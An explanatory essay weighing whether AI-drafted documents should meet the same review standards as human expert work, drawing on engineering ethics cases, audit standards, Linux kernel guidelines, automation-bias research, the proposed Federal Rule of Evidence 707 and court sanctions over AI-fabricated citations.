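# Should AI outputs face the same review standards as human expert work?

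## What review does, and what "the same standard" can mean

Review here means any check of a piece of work by someone other than its drafter before others rely on it. Expert work usually goes through it. Journals send manuscripts to outside specialists, accounting firms test a company's accounts, and a licensed engineer puts a seal on drawings before anyone builds from them. The professions developed these practices for work drafted by people, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of the drafts. The professions have to decide whether to check those drafts as they would check a colleague's.

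### Three kinds of review

*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), describes peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who usually do not belong to the journal's staff. Reviewers should receive everything relevant to their evaluation, including supplementary material, and some editors also ask an independent biostatistician to analyse trial data. The editor may disregard the reviewers' recommendations and is ultimately responsible for what the journal selects, while the authors are responsible for the accuracy of the work. ICMJE concedes that the actual value of peer review is widely debated, and that debate also bears on proposals to put AI drafts through the same procedure.

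Sign-off is a named person's approval, by which that person answers for the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the American National Society of Professional Engineers, shows how it can go wrong. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", has to produce a report on a contaminant and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review A's drafts has retired. A has AI tools draft both documents, checks the report thoroughly against journal articles, gives the plans a cursory look, and seals them. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations. The society's ethics board held that A had failed to keep "responsible charge", the duty of an engineer who seals a document to take an active part in the work from conception to completion. Looking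 over finished drawings does not meet that definition. A used to write drafts for an experienced colleague to review. Once the software did the drafting, A became the reviewer, and only the client was left to check A's work.

Professional auditors work at a greater distance from what they review. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an independent accounting firm examines them and publishes an opinion. *AS 3101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of American public companies, sets out what that opinion must contain. The auditor assesses where misstatements are likely, chooses procedures to suit those risks, and examines evidence "on a test basis", which means checking only some of the evidence behind the figures. The aim is reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement from error or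 fraud, so small errors may remain. Management is responsible for the statements and the auditor for the opinion, and even a properly done audit does not guarantee every number.

### Three meanings of "the same standard"

Most of the later argument depends on the distinction between an acceptance bar and a review procedure. An acceptance bar is how much error, and of what kind, may remain in work that passes review. A review procedure is what reviewers check, who checks it, and how much effort they spend. In the audit example, auditors hold every company to the same bar, fair presentation "in all material respects", but they plan different tests for different companies because the risks differ, and few people would call this unfair to the riskier company.

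So a person who asks for "the same standard" for AI and human work may be asking for any of these:

- **The same acceptance bar.** An AI-drafted document that passes review may contain no more error, and no worse error, than a human-drafted one.
- **The same review procedure.** Reviewers put both documents through identical steps with identical effort.
- **The same person held responsible.** Whoever would have answered for the human draft answers for the AI draft too.

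One can accept some of these and reject others, as the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, do. Contributors propose changes to the code, and maintainers decide which to accept. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, whatever tool wrote it. Its companion page, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies a right to submit the code. Only a human may add it, and that human takes full responsibility. The kernel's rule about who is responsible for code is therefore the same whether or not AI wrote it.

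The Linux kernel documentation does, however, set a different review procedure for generated code. Anyone who submits an automatically generated change should "expect additional scrutiny in proportion to how much of it was generated". A maintainer may ask for extra testing, ask for a fuller explanation to check that the submitter understands the code, or review human-written changes first. When an AI assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to build a reproducer, which is code that triggers the fault on demand, because many unverified reports turn out to be invalid. Neither documentation page sets a different limit on how faulty a generated change may be once it is in the kernel. A maintainer can consistently hold AI code to the same standard of correctness, and its human submitter to the same accountability, while checking it more closely than other code.

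However, the guidelines allow several policies, since a maintainer may also treat a generated contribution like any other or reject it outright. They also cover all generated content, including the output of older, rule-based tools that are not considered AI. Hansen (2026), in *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst*, described the January text as containing "fundamentally no new or unique rules". On that reading, kernel developers had always checked machine-made changes differently, and chatbots only prompted them to write the practice down.

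American engineering regulators have arrived at a similar combination. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, holds engineers fully responsible for work they seal, however much AI contributed. But engineers who use AI must also be able to reproduce the output without any AI program, and must keep records of the data inputs, the processing methods, their assessment of the tool and the steps taken to validate its results. NSPE is less specific, saying that technical work from an AI tool needs "at least the same level of scrutiny" as work by a person. "At least" allows for more, and "scrutiny" could refer to the bar or to the procedure, so advocates of identical treatment and advocates of extra checks could both cite the sentence.

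Holding the same person responsible is the least disputed of the three demands. Medical editors agree on it with the engineers and the kernel developers. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship on the ground that a chatbot can't answer for a paper's accuracy, integrity or originality, and leaves that responsibility with the humans who submit it. But this demand also settles the least, because a responsible person can still miss errors. Engineer A was responsible for the plans throughout, and the safety features were still missing. Responsibility gives a reviewer a reason to look for errors, but whether the reviewer finds them depends on the review procedure and on what errors the work contains.

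### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Call the share of a draft's errors that a review finds its catch rate, and call an error still in the work after review an escaped error. Then

escaped errors = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate).

Lijo (2026) states the same relation in probabilities in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves: the chance that defective work goes out is the chance that the draft was defective times the chance that the check missed the defect. A defect here is whatever the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a failing test.

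Take a human draft with 1,000 factual claims, of which 40 are wrong. Review catches half of the errors, so 20 escape. Now take an AI draft of the same length with only 30 wrong claims. To do as well as the human draft, it too may let through at most 20, which means that its review has to find at least 10 of the 30. That is a catch rate of one third. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

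| Draft | Wrong claims per 1,000 | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| AI | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| AI | 30 | 33.3% | 20 |
| AI | 30 | 20% | 24 |

If reviewers catch errors in the AI draft as well as they catch them in the human one, readers are better off with the AI draft. If reviewers catch only 20% of the AI draft's errors, 24 remain, and it ends up with more errors than the human draft despite starting with fewer. An AI draft that started with fewer than 20 errors would be more accurate without review than the human draft is after review. One that started with 60 would need a catch rate of two thirds to match the reviewed human draft.

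A low error rate in AI drafts is therefore not enough to justify lighter review, and a high one does not necessarily make the finished work worse, because the result also depends on what share of the errors review catches. The same review steps may find half of the errors in one kind of draft and a fifth of those in another, so people may have to choose between using the same procedure and holding finished work to the same standard.

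A reviewer's catch rate can fall because the reviewer spends less time or because the errors take longer to find. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of having found a given defect after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding the defect after about three and a half minutes, but only a 20% chance after just over one minute. Real reviewers will not follow the curve exactly. Engineer A's case partly illustrates the effect of spending less time. The report got a thorough check and its text contained no inaccuracies, while the plans got only a quick look and went out with serious faults, though these were different tasks and probably not equally hard for the software.

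Simple counting treats all errors as equally serious, although a missing safety valve matters more than a misspelt name. It is also accurate only if reviewers correct the errors they find without adding others. And it requires a catch rate, which is hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary draft contains. One way to estimate the rate is a planted-error test, in which someone inserts known errors into a piece of work before review and counts how many the reviewers find. Another option is to skip the catch rate and measure the defects that remain in finished work. Lijo proposes an independent audit of work done with and without AI, by auditors who do not know which is which. Lijo calls the difference between the two defect rates excess escaped defects. In the example above, the AI draft reviewed at a 20% catch rate has four more wrong claims per thousand than the human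 draft, and the one reviewed at 50% has five fewer.

### How drafts and reviewers go wrong

A source's error profile is how often it errs, in what ways, how seriously, and how visibly. Visibility is the easiest of these to overlook. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, added to the committee's recommendations in January 2026, warns that AI can produce authoritative-sounding output that is incorrect, incomplete or biased. A reader who takes good prose as a sign of good work is more likely to miss such errors than clumsily written ones. The client in the engineering case found the AI-drafted introduction exceptionally polished and asked for edits to the section on groundwater data. The best-known errors of this sort are fabricated citations, which are references or quotations that do not exist. Language models often produce them, and they look real until someone tries to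 find the source.

Provenance means who or what produced each part of a piece of work. Any rule that treats AI drafts differently depends on it. The kernel developers ask contributors to name the tools they used, mark which portions of the change the tools affected, and include the prompts if a short set of them generated most of the code. Medical journals should require authors to disclose AI use when they submit. The engineers' ethics board favoured transparency where AI plays a substantial role, but found no general duty to tell the client.

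The remaining two terms describe the reviewer, and both come from research on aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Automation Bias*, an early study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking, and distinguished two resulting errors. A pilot makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem that the automation did not flag, and a commission error by following a wrong automated instruction without checking it against other instruments. Similarly, someone reviewing a draft may overlook a missing safety feature because nothing in the text draws attention to it, or may approve a wrong figure while the correct one is open in another window.

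Automation complacency is checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. The standard account of complacency and automation bias is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature. They argue that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found both effects in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

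Researchers still disagree about whether to distinguish complacency from bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because a complacent reviewer checks fewer claims, while a biased one may check a claim, see evidence against it, and let it stand. Both lower the catch rate, but a rule that makes people check more claims will help only with complacency. Romeo and Conti also report a finding from earlier work that more accurate automation can strengthen users' trust and so make over-reliance more likely. If that holds for drafts, the drafter's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate are not independent, and weaker review may offset part of the benefit of a drafter that makes fewer errors. Experiments can test whether reviewers behave this way. In label experiments,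 for example, people judge identical work that the researchers describe to some of them as human-made and to others as AI-made.

There are three competing positions on how to review AI drafts. The first is that all work should meet the same standard and go through the same checks, whoever or whatever wrote it. The second is to keep the same standard but add checks for any draft written by AI. The third is to set the amount of checking by the measured error of the source and by the stakes, so that a reliable AI system might get less review than a careless human, and an untested AI system much more. Supporters of these positions disagree on four questions: whether AI drafts fail differently from human drafts, whether reviewers check them less carefully, how both kinds of draft have fared under the same checks, and whether anyone can enforce a separate standard when it is easy to hide where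 a draft came from.

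## The case for one standard for all work

The simplest argument for treating all work alike is that a claim is true or false whoever wrote it. A wrong dose in a treatment guideline harms the patient whether a doctor or a chatbot drafted it, and a judge who relies on a non-existent case makes a mistake whoever invented the case. Supporters conclude that reviewers should judge the work and ignore where it came from. Some journals already hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation does not sway them.

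The case for one standard is hard to rebut when it concerns how good work must be to be accepted. Errors that reviewers miss harm the people who rely on a document, and the harm is the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would be strange for a hospital to tolerate more wrong doses from its software than from its staff, or the reverse.

This argument is much weaker as a case for an identical review procedure. Reviewers rarely have time to check every claim, and knowing the source can help them choose which ones to check. A senior lawyer reads a trainee's first brief more closely than an experienced colleague's. A given sentence is true or false regardless of who wrote it, but the trainee's is more likely to be false. A supporter of identical checks can reply that "AI" is too broad a category to help, since it covers both a free chatbot and a carefully tested medical system, just as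 "human" covers both the trainee and the specialist. That is a fair point, but it supports basing checks on each source's record rather than making them identical.

### The argument from the signature

Professional bodies mostly use another argument, that whoever signs a piece of work is responsible for all of it. The American Bar Association took this position in Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, which applied lawyers' existing duties to the technology, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of assistants. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief is therefore as responsible for its citations as if a junior colleague had written them. American judges have already sanctioned lawyers for fabricated citations under rules that predate chatbots.

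The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar rule for its 2026 meeting. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, including anything a language model produced, and reviewers are responsible for their reviews in the same way. Medical editors reason similarly when they refuse to list a chatbot as an author.

If whoever signs a document is responsible for its errors, nobody has to establish which sentences came from a machine before deciding who is at fault, and the signer can't use the software's fabrications as a defence. This also places responsibility on someone who can do something about the errors, since the signer chooses the tool, decides how long to spend checking and can refuse to sign.

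But neither the ABA nor ICLR demands identical checks. Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not necessarily read every contract if the lawyer has already tried the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the documents and found them accurate. That is close to setting checks by measured error. ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of language models, so its procedure takes account of how a paper was written. Both bodies hold the same person responsible whether a human or an AI wrote the draft, but both allow AI drafts to go through different steps.

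### What an engineer's seal requires

The engineers' rule of responsible charge is a good test of this argument because it requires more than a signer who is willing to take the blame. When American lawyers sign a federal court filing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. A partner can let a junior lawyer write the whole brief, then check it and sign. An engineer who did the equivalent would break the responsible charge rule, as Engineer A did by only reviewing finished drawings.

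Signing an AI draft does not meet that rule if the engineer types a short request, receives a full set of plans and only then starts checking, however careful the check. A longer look at the plans might well have shown Engineer A what was missing, but it would not have made A a participant in the design. An engineer who sets the design criteria, chooses the materials, works out the loads and then uses software to draw up those decisions has a good claim to responsible charge. The ethics board objected to how A had used the drafting tool but did not rule out such tools.

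The hard cases arise when the software proposes a layout and the engineer adopts it. NSPE lets engineers leave decisions to people under their supervision and control, so these cases depend largely on whether directing a language model is enough like supervising a junior engineer. A junior can explain why she chose a pipe diameter, and the supervisor learns from the conversation where the design is weak. A language model also produces explanations on request, but they may not match how it arrived at the design.

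North Carolina's licensing board avoids this question by requiring engineers to be able to reproduce the output without AI. Some engineers already face a similar rule for human work. In Florida, an engineer who takes over another engineer's sealed plans and wants to reuse them under a new seal must be able to document having redone the original engineer's work, including the calculations and site visits, but need not redraw the plans.

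A likely reason for such strictness is that finished drawings don't show the designer's assumptions or rejected alternatives, so a reviewer who sees only the drawings has to notice what was left out, such as a missing valve. Engineering does apply one rule to human and AI drafts, but that rule requires much more than checking and signing. People who hold up the engineer's seal as the model for AI drafts should accept that engineers would spend much of the time saved on drafting taking part in the design.

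### The easier route, and Rule 702

Supporters also argue that two standards invite people to choose the easier one. If AI drafts face harder checks, authors have a reason to hide their use of AI, which is often difficult to detect. If AI drafts face easier checks, people can use a machine to get a conclusion accepted that would have failed if it came from a person. American courts may already have the second problem. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, the clearest attempt so far to hold machine output to the test for human experts, would fix it.

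In an American trial, ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions. Jurors can't easily tell a sound specialist method from a bad one, so the judge reviews expert testimony before the jury hears it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs this review. Lawyers often call it the Daubert standard, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The expert must have suitable qualifications, and the party that calls the expert (the "proponent") must show that four further things are more likely than not:

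- **(a)** the testimony will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- **(b)** it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- **(c)** it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- **(d)** it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Suppose a patient sues a doctor for missing a tumour, and a radiologist testifies that the tumour was visible on an early scan. Jurors can't read scans, so the opinion would help them. The radiologist must have seen the relevant images, used a method of reading them that works, and applied it properly to this patient. The judge decides only whether the opinion is probably reliable enough for a jury to weigh, not whether it is right, so many mistaken opinions can be admitted.

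Now suppose that the patient's lawyer has an AI diagnostic report that reaches the same conclusion. The law firm Proskauer notes that the rule's drafters used a similar example. If a radiologist relies on the report while testifying, Rule 702 applies as usual. But the lawyer could instead call the technician who ran the software. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee was concerned that Rule 702 does not clearly cover machine output presented without an expert. One of its examples was facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party can also submit some machine records with only a written certificate, which shows that the record is authentic but not that it is accurate.

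The proposed rule would have closed this gap by requiring the proponent of machine-generated evidence to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d) when the evidence is introduced without an expert and would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee considered amending Rule 702 itself but decided against it, partly because the rule had just changed in 2023 and partly because a section on machines would fit poorly in a rule meant for experts of every kind. It acted because it thought a party should not be able to avoid the reliability test by choosing not to call an expert.

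### The comments on Rule 707

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026, and 59 written comments arrived by the deadline. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it; the minutes don't classify the other two. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put the total at more than 70 in the agenda book for its May meeting.

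Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried about the effect on evidence that courts admit every day, such as location data and surveillance footage. The published draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales, but commenters found that phrase vague. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice shaped the rule, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported. Her wording gets closer to what worried the committee. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, explained the difference to the committee using the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use on seized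 phones. An exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that infers the owner's key contacts from that copy is doing an analyst's job.

Others called the rule redundant. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the ABA emphatically opposed it, arguing that the existing expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The Department of Justice also wanted no Rule 707. It told the committee that judges can already demand an expert when they need one, and that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet appeared in court. Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that it was time for a rule. Roth answered the related fear that the rule would encourage AI evidence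 without experts by saying that "the status quo already allows this".

This dispute damages the case for one standard less than the hostile comments suggest. The ABA assumed that machine analysis should meet the test for experts, and disputed only whether courts need a new rule to apply it. The committee seems to have the better argument on that question. Rule 702 governs what "a witness who is qualified as an expert" may say, and a technician who presents a printout does not claim to be an expert. It is harder to judge whether this gap causes enough trouble to justify a rule, because the two sides disagreed about how often such evidence comes up.

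A statement in the packet for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) raised a deeper objection. It described Rule 702(a) to (d) as "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses", which each reader would have to translate into terms that fit models and algorithms. On this view, the committee should write admissibility standards for machine opinions directly. The objection has some merit. It is fairly clear what it means for a radiologist to have "sufficient facts or data", but for an AI system the phrase might refer to the patient's scans, the millions of images in the training data, or both. Rule 707 also borrows only the four lettered requirements, so nothing in it corresponds to the requirement that a human expert be qualified.

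The committee replied that separate standards would produce an odd result. Because experts often use AI themselves, the same diagnostic report would face one set of rules when a radiologist presented it and another when a technician did. Applying the machine test in both situations would not help much. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee as its Reporter, warned that this would create a "confusing system", in which a judge would first assess the software under Rule 707 and then the expert under Rule 702. That is a good reason to keep a single test, but it doesn't make the test's wording easier to apply to software, which the committee worked on in its redraft.

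Some commenters worried about the expense of hiring experts who can explain a complex AI system, and Proskauer quotes the fear of an "uneven playing field" between poor and rich litigants. Human expert testimony is also expensive, so under equal treatment both kinds of evidence are hard for poorer parties to afford.

### The May 2026 redraft

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to proceed with Rule 707 for the time being. Capra had prepared three revised versions. One always required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have nearly merged the new rule into Rule 702. Members preferred the remaining version, which "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain" how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation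 tests showing a low error rate.

The redraft covers "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute, instead of anything machine-generated. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but exempts facts that judges may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The Department of Justice was still unhappy with the definition, which is broad enough to cover any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for objectives people set.

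The four requirements stay the same in substance, and a draft note for judges explains some of how they apply to AI, as critics had asked. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. In the tumour case, a system tested only on adults might fail if the patient was a child. Judges should also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce its output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing party has had enough information about how it works.

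When nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the committee says judges should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. It compares such a system to an expert who relies on experience alone, who must still explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. But an expert may describe how the developers trained the system and cite validation studies with a low error rate instead of explaining how it reached its result.

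By this stage the committee's one standard meant the same acceptance bar for both, with a longer review procedure for AI output. Some of the additions only asked for what human experts already provide, since they explain their methods in person and, in civil cases, the other side normally learns about those methods before trial. The questions about training data and independent evaluation go further, because software has features that a radiologist doesn't have. The drafters started from equal treatment but found that they had to ask different questions to apply the same bar.

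### Cross-examination

The most serious difference remains after the judge admits the evidence. A human expert has to answer hostile questions in front of the jury, but an AI process cannot be cross-examined, as the committee acknowledged. Under the redraft, the proponent would usually need an expert to satisfy the judge, but could then show the output to the jury without one. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-aligned group Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial with no sponsoring expert to question.

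Furman's committee offered partial substitutes. The opposing party could bring its own expert, introduce reports and data that undermine the output, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. Judges should also consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not trust it just because it came from a machine. An opponent with access to the system could even run it again on hundreds of altered inputs, which is more questioning than a human witness would tolerate. That could expose errors that cross-examination would miss, but it takes access, money and skill, and a party without them would have little to show the jury. Requiring an expert at trial would answer the objection most directly. But output from reliable software could then never be admitted without an expert, however low its error rate, and committee members wanted to keep that option.

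Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would borrow a different rule from human evidence, the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what other people told them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article, in which he observes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then use the rule's existing exceptions to decide which of them courts should admit.

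The committee had thought hearsay law was a poor fit for AI output, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin finds the framework surprisingly well suited. Both treat AI output like something from a person, but the committee compares the AI to an expert, while Bellin compares it to a speaker who hasn't come to court. Because the law applies different standards to different human statements, "the same standard as for humans" doesn't identify a single standard, at least in a courtroom.

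### The October 2026 conference

The committee postponed these questions to a conference at its autumn meeting, where technical experts and practising lawyers were to examine the redraft and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that a party presents as genuine. Rule 707 would not cover deepfakes, since it applies only when the party offering the evidence admits that AI produced it. The revised Rule 707 did not go out for a second round of comment in August, when the federal judiciary published other proposed changes to the evidence rules. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902.

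The meeting took place in Boston on October 15. The commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that an OpenAI lawyer and a Meta product director, speaking on the opening panel about deepfakes, doubted that people could reliably spot AI-made images. Brinsa also reports that the deepfake rule was still an unapproved working draft after the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's work on AI rules as stuck while lawyers and judges object. Before the meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

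Ontario may adopt rules on AI-generated evidence before the American federal courts do. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of its rules in November. American federal courts still have the gap that Rule 707 was meant to close. A radiologist who testifies about a scan must satisfy Rule 702, but a technician who presents an AI report on the same scan may not have to unless the judge requires it.

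## The case for extra checks on AI drafts

Judges seldom have time to look up everything a brief cites, so they take much of it on trust, usually with good reason. The lawyer who wrote the brief has a licence and a reputation with the court to lose, has probably written many similar briefs, and can explain how she arrived at an argument if a judge asks. A language model has no licence or reputation to protect. The lawyer using it may not know how often it gets this kind of task wrong, and its explanation of an answer may not match how it reached the answer. Supporters of extra checks conclude that the usual checks depend on safeguards that AI drafts lack. They want AI drafts to meet the same standard as human work, but to be checked more before they are accepted.

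One objection to extra checks is that a human still signs the brief, and that person has everything the model lacks. Court filings are a good place to test this objection because judges publish detailed accounts of what went wrong.

### Del Biaggio v. Bansen

On July 10, 2026, a California appeals court decided *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which Reason magazine excerpted at length. Del Biaggio's lawyer, Floyd, had filed an opening brief with fictitious quotations on points that mattered to the appeal. He told the court that his office used generative AI in line with State Bar of California guidance, and that its protocol required a human to verify all AI output against primary sources. He had added the quotations during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to check them. She had verified every source in an earlier draft, but after a brief exchange with Floyd she believed he had already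 checked the additions, so nobody did.

The court held that the plan would have been inappropriate even without the misunderstanding. Under the State Bar's guidance, a lawyer must review AI output, including the analysis and citations, before submission, and Floyd had never intended any lawyer to read the cases he was adding. The judges also relied on an older duty unrelated to software. *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision, calls it "a fundamental duty of attorneys" to read the authorities they cite and make sure they support the argument. The court ordered Floyd to pay it $1,500. It gave him some credit for admitting the unverified use of AI, but he had withdrawn the quotations only days before oral argument, more than three months after he learned of the problem.

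Both sides of the debate can use this case. Floyd would have broken the duty to read just as badly if a junior lawyer had sent him the quotations, which favours a single standard. But the paralegal's role shows how an unchanged procedure can become weaker when AI writes the draft. A lawyer who researches an argument has normally read the cases before quoting them, and the paralegal then checks for copying errors. Floyd had not read them, so the paralegal's check would have been the only one. A paralegal can confirm that a quotation appears in a case, but a lawyer has to decide whether the case supports the argument, so someone still has to do the reading that the software made it possible to skip.

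### What the signer adds

Of the four safeguards, licensing is the least weakened by AI drafting when a human signs the work, because a court can discipline the lawyer who files a draft but not the model that wrote it. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, fined the Maryland lawyer Kusmin Amarsingh $1,000 for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases in her own suit against Frontier Airlines. The court also sent its order to Maryland's attorney disciplinary authorities (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, 2026).

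Fines of this size are a weak deterrent by themselves. Suppose, using invented hours and odds, that reading the cited cases takes six hours of a lawyer's time, worth $1,800, and that skipping the reading carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1,500 fine. The expected fine is $150. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from the threat of discipline and public embarrassment, which isn't enough for some lawyers. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas had required litigants without lawyers to verify AI content. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, the court decided to extend the rule to all litigants after seeing more and more filings with unverified AI output.

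A lawyer's reputation gives the lawyer a reason to be careful and gives the judge evidence of how careful the lawyer has been. When the lawyer signs an AI draft, the reason remains, but the evidence is less useful because the lawyer earned the reputation by working differently. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found AI errors across many filings, including a motion asking for sanctions. Having seen filings that people "trusted, but never verified", the judge wrote that trust among advocates "must be earned through verification".

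Lawyers from elsewhere often have to work with local counsel, a lawyer already admitted to the court who vouches for them to some degree. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but only two received $3,000 sanctions. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Doing so was honourable, but the errors had already reached the court. A reader may wrongly take a signature as evidence that the signer had time to check.

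The signer's track record doesn't transfer to the tool. An appellate specialist who has rarely misread a case may know little about how often a particular model does so, and what she learned about last year's version may not hold for this year's. She can find out by testing the model on matters she knows well, but signing does not require her to. Courts do sometimes impose extra procedures on a person because of past filings. CaseMine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice* describes a December 2025 Tenth Circuit decision about a woman who represented herself and cited eleven nonexistent decisions in her brief. The court ordered her to declare any AI use under penalty of perjury in all her future filings there. She had no law licence to lose, so the threat of a perjury charge replaced the threat of losing one.

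A signer's ability to explain the work depends on what they did before signing. Floyd had researched the same issue in the trial court without finding the quotations that the AI later supplied, which stated exactly the point he wanted to make. The judges thought this should have made him suspicious. A lawyer who had read the cases would have discovered the problem. If the cases were genuine, she could have explained to a judge why they supported her argument without knowing how the model found them.

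A signature does not guarantee that the signer has done any of this reading. This is a good argument for telling signers what they must do, as many courts have begun to do.

### Which filings the rules cover

In 2023 a New York court sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases invented by ChatGPT. Later that year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, made the best-known early attempt to require extra checks on AI drafts. It proposed that everyone who filed a document certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. LawSites' *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023) includes the text of the proposed certificate.

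Lawyers objected to the proposal. An article in The Texas Lawbook called it largely redundant and warned of "satellite litigation", or side disputes about whether a lawyer had complied with the certificate. Peter Winders of the law firm Carlton Fields had the opposite complaint, telling the Fifth Circuit (2024) that its amendment did not address the fundamental dangers of using generative AI. The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

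In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit again took up a rule requiring human checks of court filings. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked. The proposal drew only a few comments. The court adopted the rule on November 20, the first federal appeals court to do so, and the rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has checked a document before they file it. The check must confirm that every cited source exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the fullest account.

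If a filer breaks the rule, the court can fine the lawyer, the client or both. It can also order payment of the other side's costs, start disciplinary proceedings, refuse to consider an argument, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. Several of these penalties fall on clients, who usually cannot check their lawyer's citations.

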